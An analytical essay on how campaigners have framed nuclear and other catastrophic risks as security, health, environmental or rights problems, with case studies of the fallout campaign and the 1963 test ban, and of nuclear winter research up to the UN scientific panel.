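# Framing Catastrophic Risk: Public Health, Environment and Human Rights Compared with Security

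## What a frame does, and why catastrophic risks are usually treated as security problems

A catastrophic risk is a risk of loss of life or damage to civilisation on a global scale. People have campaigned about nuclear war the longest, and pandemics, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence are now usually listed with it. States control many of the means of reducing these risks. In the nuclear case they also own the weapons, so the scientists, doctors, lawyers and campaigners who want the risk reduced have to persuade governments, which requires saying what kind of problem it is. A nuclear arsenal can be described as a matter of national defence, a danger to health, a source of contamination or a wrong done to particular people.

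Scholars of communication and politics call such a description a frame. The choice of frame affects the forum, the institution that decides the issue. A defence ministry, a health assembly and a court differ in their staff, their powers and what they count as evidence. For nuclear weapons, the usual forum has been the defence ministry and the usual frame has been security. The security frame presents a risk as a threat to a state's survival or interests, for defence and foreign-policy institutions to handle.

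### The parts of a frame

In a widely used definition from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) in a way that promotes a particular reading. A full frame defines a problem, names its cause, passes a moral judgement and proposes a remedy. Entman's example is American news coverage of foreign affairs during the Cold War, in which a civil war abroad was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, atheistic aggression was the judgement, and American support for the other side was the remedy.

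Movements also need a "call to arms", the reasons that get people who already agree to act. Benford and Snow (2000) add this to diagnosis and remedy in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, a review of the sociological research. These parts can conflict. Benford found that activists in the American nuclear disarmament movement who dwelt on how severe and urgent the threat was came to doubt that they could affect it, and kept going by appealing to duty. Peace groups in the 1980s agreed on the problem but disagreed about whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated geopolitical structure, or one or both superpowers. These disagreements mattered because a diagnosis tends to limit the remedies that look reasonable, so a group that blamed the defence industry would not be satisfied by a hotline between Washington and Moscow.

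Suppose a state has a few hundred warheads. Here is the same arsenal in four frames.

| Frame | Problem | Cause | Remedy | Call to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security | An enemy could attack or coerce the country | Hostile states and their weapons | A force able to retaliate; perhaps agreed limits with rivals | Pay for defence and stand by allies |
| Public health | Death and injury on a scale no hospital could treat | Any use of the weapons, by anyone | Prevention, up to abolition | Doctors have a duty to warn |
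| Environmental | Contaminated land and water; damage to climate and harvests | Weapons production, testing and war | An end to tests, clean-up of sites, disarmament | The damage crosses borders, so every country has a stake |
| Human rights | Harm to identifiable people and a standing threat to life | The states that tested the weapons or plan to use them | Compensation, medical help, legal limits | States owe survivors an answer |

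Real campaigns mix these frames. Ritchie (2022), in *A contestation of nuclear ontologies*, coded statements that governments and campaign groups had made in disarmament diplomacy since 2010. Supporters of disarmament talked about violence to human bodies, environmental damage, colonial injustice and gender, and most of them usually drew on most of these themes. Much of this belongs to a humanitarian frame, which judges a weapon by the suffering it causes, whoever holds it. The governments that rely on nuclear weapons described a world of predatory states in which the weapons are permanently necessary. Ritchie observes that this description omits the environmental effects of nuclear testing and nuclear war.

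Much of a frame's effect comes from omissions of this kind. Entman gives the example of the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, when the news offered two remedies: war soon, or sanctions now with war probably later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside the frame, so by ordinary journalistic standards it was not news. Because it was not news, it gained few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to discuss it.

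Opponents usually respond to a frame with a counter-frame, a rival presentation of the same issue meant to cancel the first. Benford and Snow note that a counter-frame can put a movement on the defensive and can also force it to say more exactly what it wants. Chinese students in 1989 expected the state to describe their protest as turmoil and counterrevolution, so they asked for reform and chose tactics that fitted traditional ideas of self-sacrifice. The main counter-frame facing campaigners against nuclear weapons is deterrence.

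### How an issue becomes a security issue

In everyday speech "security" means safety, but its political use is more specific. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver argued that saying the word is itself an act, like making a promise or naming a ship. An official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. With Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde, Wæver developed this idea into a theory of securitization, the process by which people come to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures.

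Securitization begins when a speaker, usually someone with official standing, says that something threatens the existence of a referent object, the theory's term for what needs protection, such as a state, a population or humanity. The threat does not have to be military, or even real. If the audience accepts the claim, the authorities can do things that normal politics would not have allowed. For example, a president might tell the legislature that foreign missiles endanger the nation's survival. If the legislature agrees, a secret programme might go ahead outside the ordinary budget rules. If it does not, the president has only attempted securitization. The later formulation that Stritzel (2007) quotes from Buzan and Wæver emphasizes this shared understanding of the threat within a political community.

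The theory's weak point is its account of the audience. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the research, finds that the theory's founders gave little guidance on who the audience is or how an observer could tell that it had accepted anything. One proposal is to look for a change in policy, but policy changes by degrees. Another is to separate moral support from a formal mandate. When Britain decided to invade Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair lacked public support but obtained Parliament's agreement. This is awkward for anyone trying to influence policy on catastrophic risks, because the audience that matters may be a few hundred legislators or fewer.

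A larger difficulty arises when the referent object is everyone. States readily present each other as threats to their own citizens, but *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) recalls the theory's original view that audiences are hard to find for referent objects above the level of the state. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) conclude that none of the many attempts to securitize nuclear weapons or climate change on behalf of all humanity has succeeded so far. Governments spend heavily on nuclear security, but they have accepted the other side's weapons as the existential threat, while advocates of disarmament want them to see all nuclear weapons, including their own, that way.

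*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) offers a historical explanation of how reliance on nuclear weapons became fixed. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in* presents the argument for general readers. When the bomb was new, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, or even for world government. Harry Truman was half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time there was wide agreement about the danger, the social arrangements that had grown up around the weapons made them costly and difficult to eliminate.

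### What the security frame gives and what it costs

Treating a risk as a security problem has clear attractions. Defence ministries have large budgets and routinely spend them on preparing for events that may never happen. Heads of government deal with security in person. Threats to survival also take priority because, as Wæver explains, if the state ceases to exist, every other question on its agenda becomes irrelevant. Catastrophic risks fit this pattern closely. People who study them already speak of existential threats, and in the nuclear case the dangerous object is a weapon in military hands. The vocabulary has spread to artificial intelligence, which several governments now discuss partly as a security matter.

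Framing a risk as a security problem also has drawbacks. *Climate Change and Global Security* (2022), which asks whether climate change belongs in the security frame, reports that critics associate securitization with wider executive power, secrecy, suspended rights, state violence and a weaker rule of law. It adds that many government agencies already treat climate change as a security issue. Wæver objects that the state and its elites ultimately decide what counts as security, so they can redefine it when others use security arguments to press for changes they oppose.

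A security frame also reduces the number of people who take part. Marianne Hanson, a scholar of international relations, lists decision-making by a select few and the relative absence of humanitarian considerations among the things that made nuclear weapons seem normal. Ritchie points to specialist terms such as "counter-force" and "hard-target kill", which leave the bomb's victims almost invisible. Outsiders who want to be heard in such a forum have to learn this language, and may then find little room in it to express their original objection.

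The security frame also implies rivalry, because national security usually means security against somebody. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*, contrasts it with "common security", which adversaries seek with each other, and argues that alliances such as NATO extend national security to a larger group without changing its logic.

For disarmament campaigners, the most damaging drawback of the security frame is that it gives their opponents a ready reply. Deterrence means preventing attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. When it works, it does so because a potential attacker believes that enough of the other side's weapons would survive a first strike and that its leaders would use them. On this reasoning, the arsenal protects the nation. A campaigner who says that nuclear weapons endanger the nation has accepted national safety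 as the test, and a defence official can answer that the weapons have kept the nation safe for decades.

The absence of nuclear war between the great powers since 1945 is consistent with both successful deterrence and luck, and a single run of history cannot show which explains it. According to the lock-in argument, deterrence may be unlikely to fail in any given year, but a policy that must work forever will eventually fail, so each generation takes most of the benefit and leaves much of the expected harm to other countries and later people. Lewis-Jones also describes a war game about a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan, in which three of fifteen iterations ended in a strategic nuclear exchange. This result is not an estimate of probability, but it does show trained players failing to stop the escalation. None of this refutes an official who is concerned only with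 the next five years. The dispute is largely about whose future counts, and treating the risk as a matter of national security already gives priority to the nation's own future.

### National, human and existential security

One response is to keep the word "security" but change who or what is to be protected. Daase (2010), in *National, Societal, and Human Security*, traces how the concept widened over about fifty years from the state to society and then to the individual. *Against security* recounts how the 1994 United Nations Human Development Report promoted a "new concept of human security" that was much broader than the older military one. Definitions of human security vary, and Gasper sets out several that range from freedom from both want and fear down to physical survival under organised violence. Disarmament advocates have adopted the idea. Granoff (2022), in *Human Security*, writes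 that humanity is making itself an endangered species and that human security is the framework needed to change course.

In a 1995 essay, Wæver objected to applying the word "security" to more kinds of harm, as other writers had begun to do in the 1980s. He argued that if anything that hurts a person is a security problem, the word comes to mean whatever is politically desirable. It also keeps its associations with defence and the state, so reformers who use it may end up spreading the habits of national security into welfare or the environment.

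In 2020 the late Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, proposed humanity as another referent object. National security protects a state and human security protects individuals, while existential security would protect humanity as a whole from dangers of its own making. The tribute *Nathan Sears* lists nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics, climate change and artificial general intelligence among these dangers. Sears borrowed the pattern of securitization theory, in which an existential threat to a valued object calls for exceptional measures, and hoped that governments would treat these dangers with the urgency they reserve for war.

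Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit Sears with being the first in the study of existential risk to say explicitly what security means, but they question each part of applying the concept to humanity. They argue that humanity cannot speak for itself, so somebody must define it and choose how to protect it. Earlier definitions left out people whom colonisers called savages, and treating humanity as a single group hides how unequally people produce extreme risks and suffer from them. Hobson and Corry also distinguish a threat, which looms and has a direct cause, from a risk, which is a condition that might one day allow harm. Emergency powers against everything that might allow harm have no obvious limit. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" argument, which in their reading leads to surveillance of the whole planet. They fear a global security elite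 that acts in humanity's name and extends the power of already dominant states.

This warning draws on theory and on the record of wars that liberal states justified as protecting life; no government has yet run an existential security policy that could test it. Lewis-Jones favours existential security and thinks it probably requires nuclear abolition, but runs into the same obstacle. On this view, existential security will not succeed unless states adopt it as their own national interest. Humanity has no treasury or foreign ministry of its own, so for now anyone who wants to protect it must rely on those of states.

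### Reasons for leaving the security frame

Other advocates have preferred different frames, partly because nuclear war can seem distant. The lock-in paper reviews surveys in which many Americans and Russians gave nuclear war a sizeable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. In 1986, Howard Schuman and colleagues found that people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were current problems. People also saw nothing they could do about nuclear war. Illness from a past nuclear test, by contrast, has already happened, and the people affected can describe it.

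A change of frame also changes whose knowledge counts. When the discussion moves from missile accuracy to burns, the expert is a doctor rather than a retired general. The available forums change too. Ritchie describes two routes that required no invitation from a defence ministry: conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, and a legal case that the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested weapons, brought against the nuclear-armed states for failing to disarm.

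The new forums bring new allies, including development agencies, environmental groups, women's organisations and, above all, states without nuclear weapons. Hanson argues that the humanitarian approach gave those states a degree of agency that the older treaty system had denied them. They used it to negotiate the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons.

But the governments that have nuclear weapons rejected that treaty. Hanson concedes that it has trouble changing their practices and sees its value in its long-term influence on norms. Ritchie, who worked in support of the treaty through a United Nations research institute, goes further, calling the two sides' views of nuclear weapons irreconcilable. That would explain why attempts to reconcile them have achieved so little. If Ritchie is right, an advocate who leaves the security frame will get many governments to listen but may lose the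 attention of the nine that have nuclear weapons.

### Judging whether a frame worked

Whether the exchange is worth making depends on the case, and five questions help compare campaigns. Who gained the authority to speak? Which forum decided? What remedy followed from the way advocates framed the problem? Who joined the coalition, and who left it? What did policymakers (the elected politicians, officials and advisers involved in public decisions) then do? The last question is the easiest to answer misleadingly, because a campaign can move public opinion without winning a treaty or a law, and it can win a treaty that the states or firms that control the danger ignore.

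Evidence on opinion comes largely from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign respondents to read different texts and then compare their answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so researchers can attribute differences in the answers to the texts. Entman recounts the best-known framing experiment, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked subjects to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain; the other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72 percent of subjects, but by only 22 percent when the outcomes were described in terms of deaths (400 people die for certain, or a one-third chance that nobody dies).

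That experiment changed the wording and kept the facts fixed. Health and security messages can't be compared this way because each brings in different facts. A closer parallel is a survey on AIDS that Entman quotes from Paul Sniderman and colleagues. A majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. The result shows that a frame can change what a majority supports, but not which element of the text causes the change. If a health message quotes a doctor and describes burned children while a security message mentions Russia, any of these might account for the difference in responses.

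Reading a single text also differs from being exposed to a campaign. Respondents see one text, usually with no opposing reply, and report a view minutes later. Unless researchers add a counter-frame and ask again after some weeks, nobody knows whether the effect would survive opposition or the passage of time. The AIDS result should worry an advocate because whoever speaks next can use the other wording.

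Officials are even harder to influence. Entman notes that people can miss even an idea that a text emphasises if it does not fit what they already believe. A member of the public may have thought very little about nuclear strategy, while a defence planner has spent a career on it and has a minister's position to defend. A framing effect measured on the public is therefore weak evidence of how officials would respond.

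## Environment: radioactive fallout and nuclear winter

Opponents of nuclear weapons have built two large campaigns on the environmental frame. The first, in the 1950s and early 1960s, was about radioactive fallout from weapons tests, which laboratories could already measure in milk. The second, in the 1980s, was about nuclear winter, a collapse of climate and harvests that scientists predicted from models but could not observe without a nuclear war. The fallout campaign preceded a treaty that three nuclear powers signed. Nuclear winter's effect on policy is still disputed, as is part of the science.

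### From a test site to a child's tooth

When a large nuclear weapon explodes near the ground, the fireball sucks up soil and mixes it with the radioactive remains of split atoms. Heavy particles fall within hours, while fine ones rise into the stratosphere and can circle the globe for months or years before they come down. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo dropped fallout on Marshall Islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone. One of the fishermen died that September, and fallout became world news. Some of the Marshall Islanders later sought compensation.

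Strontium-90, which loses half its radioactivity in about 29 years, worried scientists most. The Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet for the public, explained how it enters the body. Rain and snow carry strontium-90 to the ground. Because it resembles calcium chemically, plants take up both from the soil, cows eat the plants, and both elements pass into the milk. Milk supplied about half of the strontium-90 in the human diet. Growing children need a lot of calcium, so they store strontium in their bones and teeth.

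Milk teeth are convenient evidence because they begin to form before birth and children shed them anyway. A tooth lost at age six or seven preserves a record of what the mother and infant ate years earlier. The Committee for Nuclear Information, which scientists and other St. Louis residents had founded in April 1958, began collecting teeth that December. Volunteers under the physician Louise Reiss distributed forms through schools, libraries, churches and drugstores, and each donor received a badge reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". Alvarez and Mangano (2022) put the total at 320,000 teeth.

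The federal government, which was exploding the bombs, also paid for much of the measurement. Washington University in St. Louis records an initial five-year grant of $197,454 from the US Public Health Service. The laboratory opened only in 1961, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia, with a radiation counter shielded by steel from a First World War battleship. (Steel made before 1945 contains no fallout of its own.)

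The average St. Louis child born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*. The tooth survey did not follow the children to see who became ill, as the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* points out, so it measured their exposure but not how much harm the strontium had done.

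### Pauling's petition and SANE

Campaigners had to fill that gap with estimates. In May 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling gave a speech at Washington University against nuclear testing. He then drafted an appeal with two colleagues, including the biologist Barry Commoner, who helped found the St. Louis committee the next year. The appeal stated that every test added to the radioactive burden on people everywhere and would increase the number of children born with serious defects. By January 1958, when Pauling delivered it to the United Nations, more than 9,000 scientists from over forty countries had signed it.

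The physicist Edward Teller, who wanted testing to continue, answered that worldwide fallout was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight. Teller and Pauling were partly talking about different quantities, individual risk and total deaths. If fallout raised each person's chance of a fatal cancer by one in 100,000, nobody would notice the risk in their own life, but it would mean 30,000 deaths among the three billion people then alive. It was uncertain whether very small doses cause cancer in proportion to their size, and this is still hard to test directly. There was also a separate moral question of whether a government may impose even a small risk on people in other countries who never agreed to it.

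The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, campaigned publicly against nuclear testing from 1957 with newspaper advertisements and rallies. Its founders wanted general disarmament and chose an end to testing as a concrete first step. A full-page advertisement in April 1962 showed Benjamin Spock, the country's best-known paediatrician, looking down at a small girl under the words "Dr. Spock is worried". It appealed to parents and made health and the environment hard to separate. Parents could ask what was in their children's milk without knowing anything about missiles, and military officers had no special authority on the question.

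### What produced the 1963 treaty

Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. In the preamble, the three governments said they wished to "put an end to the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances". The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it took effect on 10 October.

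The dates do not fit well with popular histories, which often give the teeth most of the credit for the treaty. According to The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014), the St. Louis research "ultimately persuaded" President John F. Kennedy to sign, and the St. Louis Beacon's *Baby teeth from the '50s still helping medicine* (2008) makes much the same claim. But children born in 1963 lost their first teeth around 1969, so the fiftyfold increase cannot have influenced a treaty signed six years earlier. Kennedy could have seen early results that Reiss published in *Science* in November 1961, which showed rising levels in children born in the first half of the 1950s. Five months later he resumed atmospheric testing anyway, and the United States conducted 96 tests in 1962, more than in any other year.

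Alvarez and Mangano make the more modest claim that the survey played an important role in ratification. Eric Reiss, a Washington University physician, presented its results to the Senate when he testified for the treaty. Their claim is easier to believe, but the Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19, so it is unclear whether the testimony changed any votes.

The evidence for the wider fallout campaign is better. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later credited mainly Pauling, SANE and Women Strike for Peace, rather than arms controllers inside the government, with moving the president towards the treaty. He also remembered telling Kennedy that rain washed fallout out of the clouds, and Kennedy looking out of the window and asking whether it was in the rain outside. The historian Lawrence Wittner relies on such testimony in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), the fullest case for the movement's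 influence. These insiders had no obvious reason to flatter protesters, but their memories could be mistaken.

Fallout cannot explain the timing, however. The Western governments had offered to ban tests in the atmosphere only in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had refused each time. In October 1962, the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. On 28 October, the day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, Kennedy wrote back that both countries should give priority to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and to a test ban. But talks on a complete ban stalled over how many inspections each side would allow on its territory. The Americans had come down to seven a year, and the Soviets offered two or three.

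Negotiators avoided this obstacle by leaving underground tests, which needed inspection, out of the ban. Other countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, but they could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. Norman Cousins, a co-founder of SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech in June 1963, and Khrushchev accepted a partial ban in July. Some historians add that both governments wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and Marc Trachtenberg ties the treaty to the settlement of West Germany's non-nuclear status. Both superpowers had also just completed large series of tests, so they gave up less by ending atmospheric testing than they would have two years earlier.

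Kennedy's television address of 26 July 1963 mixes these motives, giving four reasons for the treaty: lower tension, an end to the dangers of fallout, a check on the spread of weapons, and limits on the arms race that would strengthen American security. On fallout, he spoke of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones" (quoted in CounterPunch's *Nuclear Fallout and Baby Teeth*, 2022). Most plausibly, the fallout campaign created the demand for a ban and helped determine what it covered, while the missile crisis and the decision to drop inspections explain why the governments agreed in 1963.

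### Testing moves underground

The treaty ended nearly all fallout from the three countries that signed it first. France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but worldwide exposure peaked in 1963 and has since dropped to a small fraction of that level. The treaty worked as a measure against contamination, and Alvarez and Mangano call it the first global environmental agreement.

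It did not stop weapons testing. The following counts come from the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington. They are split at the end of 1962 because none of the three countries tested a weapon in the atmosphere after that.

| Country | Tests to the end of 1962 | Tests from 1963 onwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 300 | 730 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 |
| Britain | 23 | 22 |
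| Total | 544 | 1,246 |

More than two-thirds of these countries' tests took place after the campaign had won. The American military chiefs supported ratifying the treaty on condition that the government ran a vigorous underground testing programme, kept the weapons laboratories strong and stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests. The Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

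The movement also lost its best issue, fallout. In an article on the years from 1963 to 1980, the historian Paul Boyer described a shift "from activism to apathy" among Americans. He gave several causes, including the Vietnam War, which drew protesters away, and the fact that nuclear tests were no longer visible. Parents who had joined because of strontium in milk had little reason to stay once strontium levels were falling. SANE's founders had meant the test ban as a first step, but many supporters had joined for the ban itself.

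### How a nuclear war could cause a famine

Concern about nuclear winter brought the environment back into the debate twenty years later. Nuclear explosions over cities would start enormous fires. Burning fuel, plastics and buildings produce black soot, which absorbs sunlight and heats the surrounding air. As this air rises, it can carry the soot into the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash it out, so it may stay for years and spread around the world. Less sunlight then reaches the ground, so the surface cools, rainfall drops, growing seasons shorten and harvests fail, even in countries that took no part in the war.

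Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention in 1982 to the smoke from fires that a nuclear war would start. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the paper in *Science* that made the idea of nuclear winter famous. In many of their simulated wars of several thousand megatons, light fell to a few percent of normal and temperatures on land dropped to between -15 and -25°C. Even a war of 100 megatons could have large climatic effects if the targets were cities. Sagan, a well-known astronomer and broadcaster, had described the results in a popular Sunday magazine two months earlier, which annoyed scientists who thought publicity should wait for publication.

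In a *Foreign Affairs* article that winter, Sagan also argued that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the threshold for a climatic catastrophe, which he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads. Together they then had more than 50,000.

The 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without oceans, seasons or geography. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported that three-dimensional models gave much milder cooling, partly because the oceans hold heat and smoke spreads unevenly. They thought the result looked more like autumn than winter and saw no sharp threshold like the one Sagan had proposed. They still expected serious damage to farming, and a short summer frost can destroy a rice crop. But "nuclear autumn" became a shorthand for dismissing the whole idea. Sagan's reputation suffered again in 1991, after warnings that smoke from burning Kuwaiti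 oil wells might disrupt harvests across Asia. Most of the smoke stayed low and the effects were regional.

### Reagan and Gorbachev

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev both spoke of nuclear winter. In a *New York Times* interview in February 1985, Reagan recalled that a volcano in the nineteenth century had caused snow in July, and asked, if one volcano could do that, what a whole nuclear exchange would do. Gorbachev said in 2000 that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. Soviet scientists had run their own simulations, and some of them had access to the leadership. The world's stock of warheads peaked in 1986 and then fell.

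This shows that the idea had reached the top of both governments, but it is weaker evidence that the idea changed what they did. Reagan had said in April 1982, more than a year before the *Science* paper, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Gorbachev had an exhausted economy to rescue and, from April 1986, the Chernobyl disaster to deal with. He was also speaking long afterwards, about motives that reflected well on him.

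The American defence department fitted nuclear winter into its existing policy. In a March 1985 report to Congress, it accepted that severe climatic effects were possible and concluded that they made deterrence, missile defence and the modernisation of American weapons more important. This counter-frame disputed very little of the science. Officials could argue that if nuclear war would be even worse than people had thought, preventing it by deterrence mattered more. Nuclear winter probably strengthened convictions that Reagan and Gorbachev already held, but no document yet made public shows either of them giving up a weapon because of it.

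### Famine estimates and the National Academies report

Researchers returned to nuclear winter in 2007 with newer climate models, then shifted their focus from temperature to food. *Global food insecurity and famine* (2022), by Xia, Robock and colleagues, combined climate, crop and fishery models to simulate six wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The five smaller wars are between India and Pakistan, and the largest is between Russia and the United States and its allies.

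| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In every row, far more people go without food than die in the explosions, and most of them live outside the countries at war. The last column depends on assumptions about human behaviour as well as climate. Its figures are for a world in which international food trade has stopped, people have eaten the stored food, and each country gives a minimum ration to as many people as it can and nothing to the rest. Real governments might do better, or much worse if order broke down.

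The soot figures are more disputed. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a war with 100 weapons and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause a nuclear winter. Alan Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that the simulation had used an American suburb, which has much less to burn than a dense Asian city. The disagreement is largely about how much fuel the target contains and how fiercely it burns, which researchers cannot test on a real city.

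In 2021, Congress asked for an independent assessment of the "non-fallout atmospheric effects" of plausible nuclear wars (quoted in Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*), so the study excluded strontium and other radioactive fallout. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) traced the effects from explosion to society in four scenarios, ranging from one detonation to large exchanges, and identified major uncertainties at every stage. The committee recommended that US agencies support systematic comparisons of the competing models. At the launch, its members asked researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

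Uncertainty accumulates along a chain like this. If each of five estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, the final figure could at worst be 32 times too high or too low. Campaigners therefore claim too much when they quote five billion deaths as a forecast, as does anyone who finds the uncertainty reassuring, since the errors could run in either direction.

Some of the missing data would be cheap to collect. In the abstract of an October lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (CISAC, 2026), Toon suggested measuring the smoke from burning buildings, for which no measurements exist, and using satellite data to estimate the fuel in cities. No federal agency had yet set up a research programme. Toon has been an advocate on this subject since the 1983 paper, but his complaint is factual and matches the gaps that the National Academies committee listed.

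### The United Nations panel and its opponents

The United Nations last studied the global effects of nuclear war in 1988. In 2024 Ireland and New Zealand proposed a new panel of 21 scientists. The UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) gives it a mandate covering climate, radiation, public health, farming, ecosystems and the world economy, from the first days after a war to decades later. In October 2025 the panel's chair, the physicist Ana María Cetto, described its three working groups to diplomats in *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*. The groups study the physical effects of the explosions; the direct effects on people, farms and ecosystems; and the cascading damage to economies and infrastructure. The panel is to deliver its final report in 2027.

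The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the proposal by 144 votes to 3 with 30 abstentions in November 2024, and the full Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 136 to 3 with 29 abstentions. France, Russia and Britain voted against it both times. China voted in favour, and India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan abstained. The United States abstained in committee and did not vote in the Assembly. *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, mentions reports that France and Britain lobbied other NATO members to vote no. None of them did, and in the final vote nine of the alliance's 32 members, including Germany, Italy and Canada, voted yes and twenty abstained.

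Britain's ambassador, David Riley, gave its reasons in *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*. Riley argued that governments had acknowledged those consequences since the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and that a panel could produce no "new" evidence and would not bring disarmament closer. Riley also called the panel's objectives ill-defined and objected to its cost. Kuramitsu (2024) reports in *UN Members Conclude Annual Disarmament Discussion* that France also said the panel would add nothing. The American ambassador was sceptical but willing to consider taking part, and insisted that the work must not be politicised.

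Britain was right that everyone in the room already agreed nuclear war would be terrible, and that this agreement had not produced disarmament. Its claim that the facts are settled is much weaker. Six months after the vote, the National Academies committee found large gaps in this research, and a government of a country without nuclear weapons has good reason to ask whether a war on another continent would starve its people. Describing the effects as "devastating" does not answer that question. The vote on separate parts of the resolution is also hard to reconcile with Britain's claim. Three states voted against even the paragraph acknowledging accumulated evidence of long-term, large-scale effects, according to the United Nations' *55th plenary meeting (resumed), 79th session* (2024), a machine transcript that does not name them.

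The American worry about politics also has some basis. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said in April 2026 that the panel should communicate the true costs of deterrence policies and of possessing nuclear weapons. In the same speech, *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*, she promised that the panel would avoid alarmism. But the scientists' mandate is to study the effects of a war, and a government that relies on deterrence will say that its policy prevents one. If the panel studies only those effects, its opponents will find its report harder to dismiss.

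### Does a shared atmosphere restrain the attacker?

The environmental frame attracts disarmament campaigners because it seems to appeal to the nuclear-armed states' own interests. Unlike most arguments for disarmament, it does not depend on planners caring about people in other countries. Xia and colleagues note that soot that reaches the upper atmosphere spreads worldwide, whichever countries are fighting. A country that destroyed all of an enemy's weapons in a surprise attack and suffered no retaliation would still see its own harvests fail if the attack burned enough cities. Robock and Toon have called this "self-assured destruction".

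The argument that nuclear winter would deter a state from using nuclear weapons applies best to a large first strike on cities. It is weaker for retaliation, because a state that has just been hit may think it has little left to lose. A defence official can welcome nuclear winter as another reason for everyone to be careful, as the Pentagon did in 1985. But a threat to retaliate becomes harder to believe if carrying it out would starve the country that made it. Nuclear-armed governments have faced a version of that difficulty for decades without giving up the threat.

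The other objection is that weapons designers can treat environmental damage as a design fault. In June 1957, as the campaign for a test ban grew, Teller and two colleagues told President Eisenhower that they could develop nearly fallout-free bombs if testing continued for some years. The promise of a "clean" bomb became an argument against a ban. A similar response to nuclear winter was to propose using smaller, more accurate warheads and aiming them away from cities. Sagan had foreseen this in 1983, and the Pentagon's 1985 report presented such weapons as a way to limit the climatic effects.

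How much the environmental argument led to smaller warheads in practice is less clear. The average yield of American warheads had been falling since about 1960, mainly because more accurate missiles did not need such large explosions. The environmental argument therefore cannot have started the trend, but it gave officials another justification for it. Whether smaller weapons are an improvement is disputed, because a war fought with them would produce less soot but leaders might be more willing to start one.

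The record of the two campaigns fits the objection better than the hope. Three nuclear-armed states did accept binding limits because of concern about fallout, but they could still test underground, which addressed the complaint and left their arsenals alone. There is no similar alternative for nuclear winter if the remedy is very deep cuts, and no nuclear-armed state has publicly given up a weapon or a target because of it. China voted for the UN panel while expanding its arsenal, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates had passed 600 warheads by 2025.

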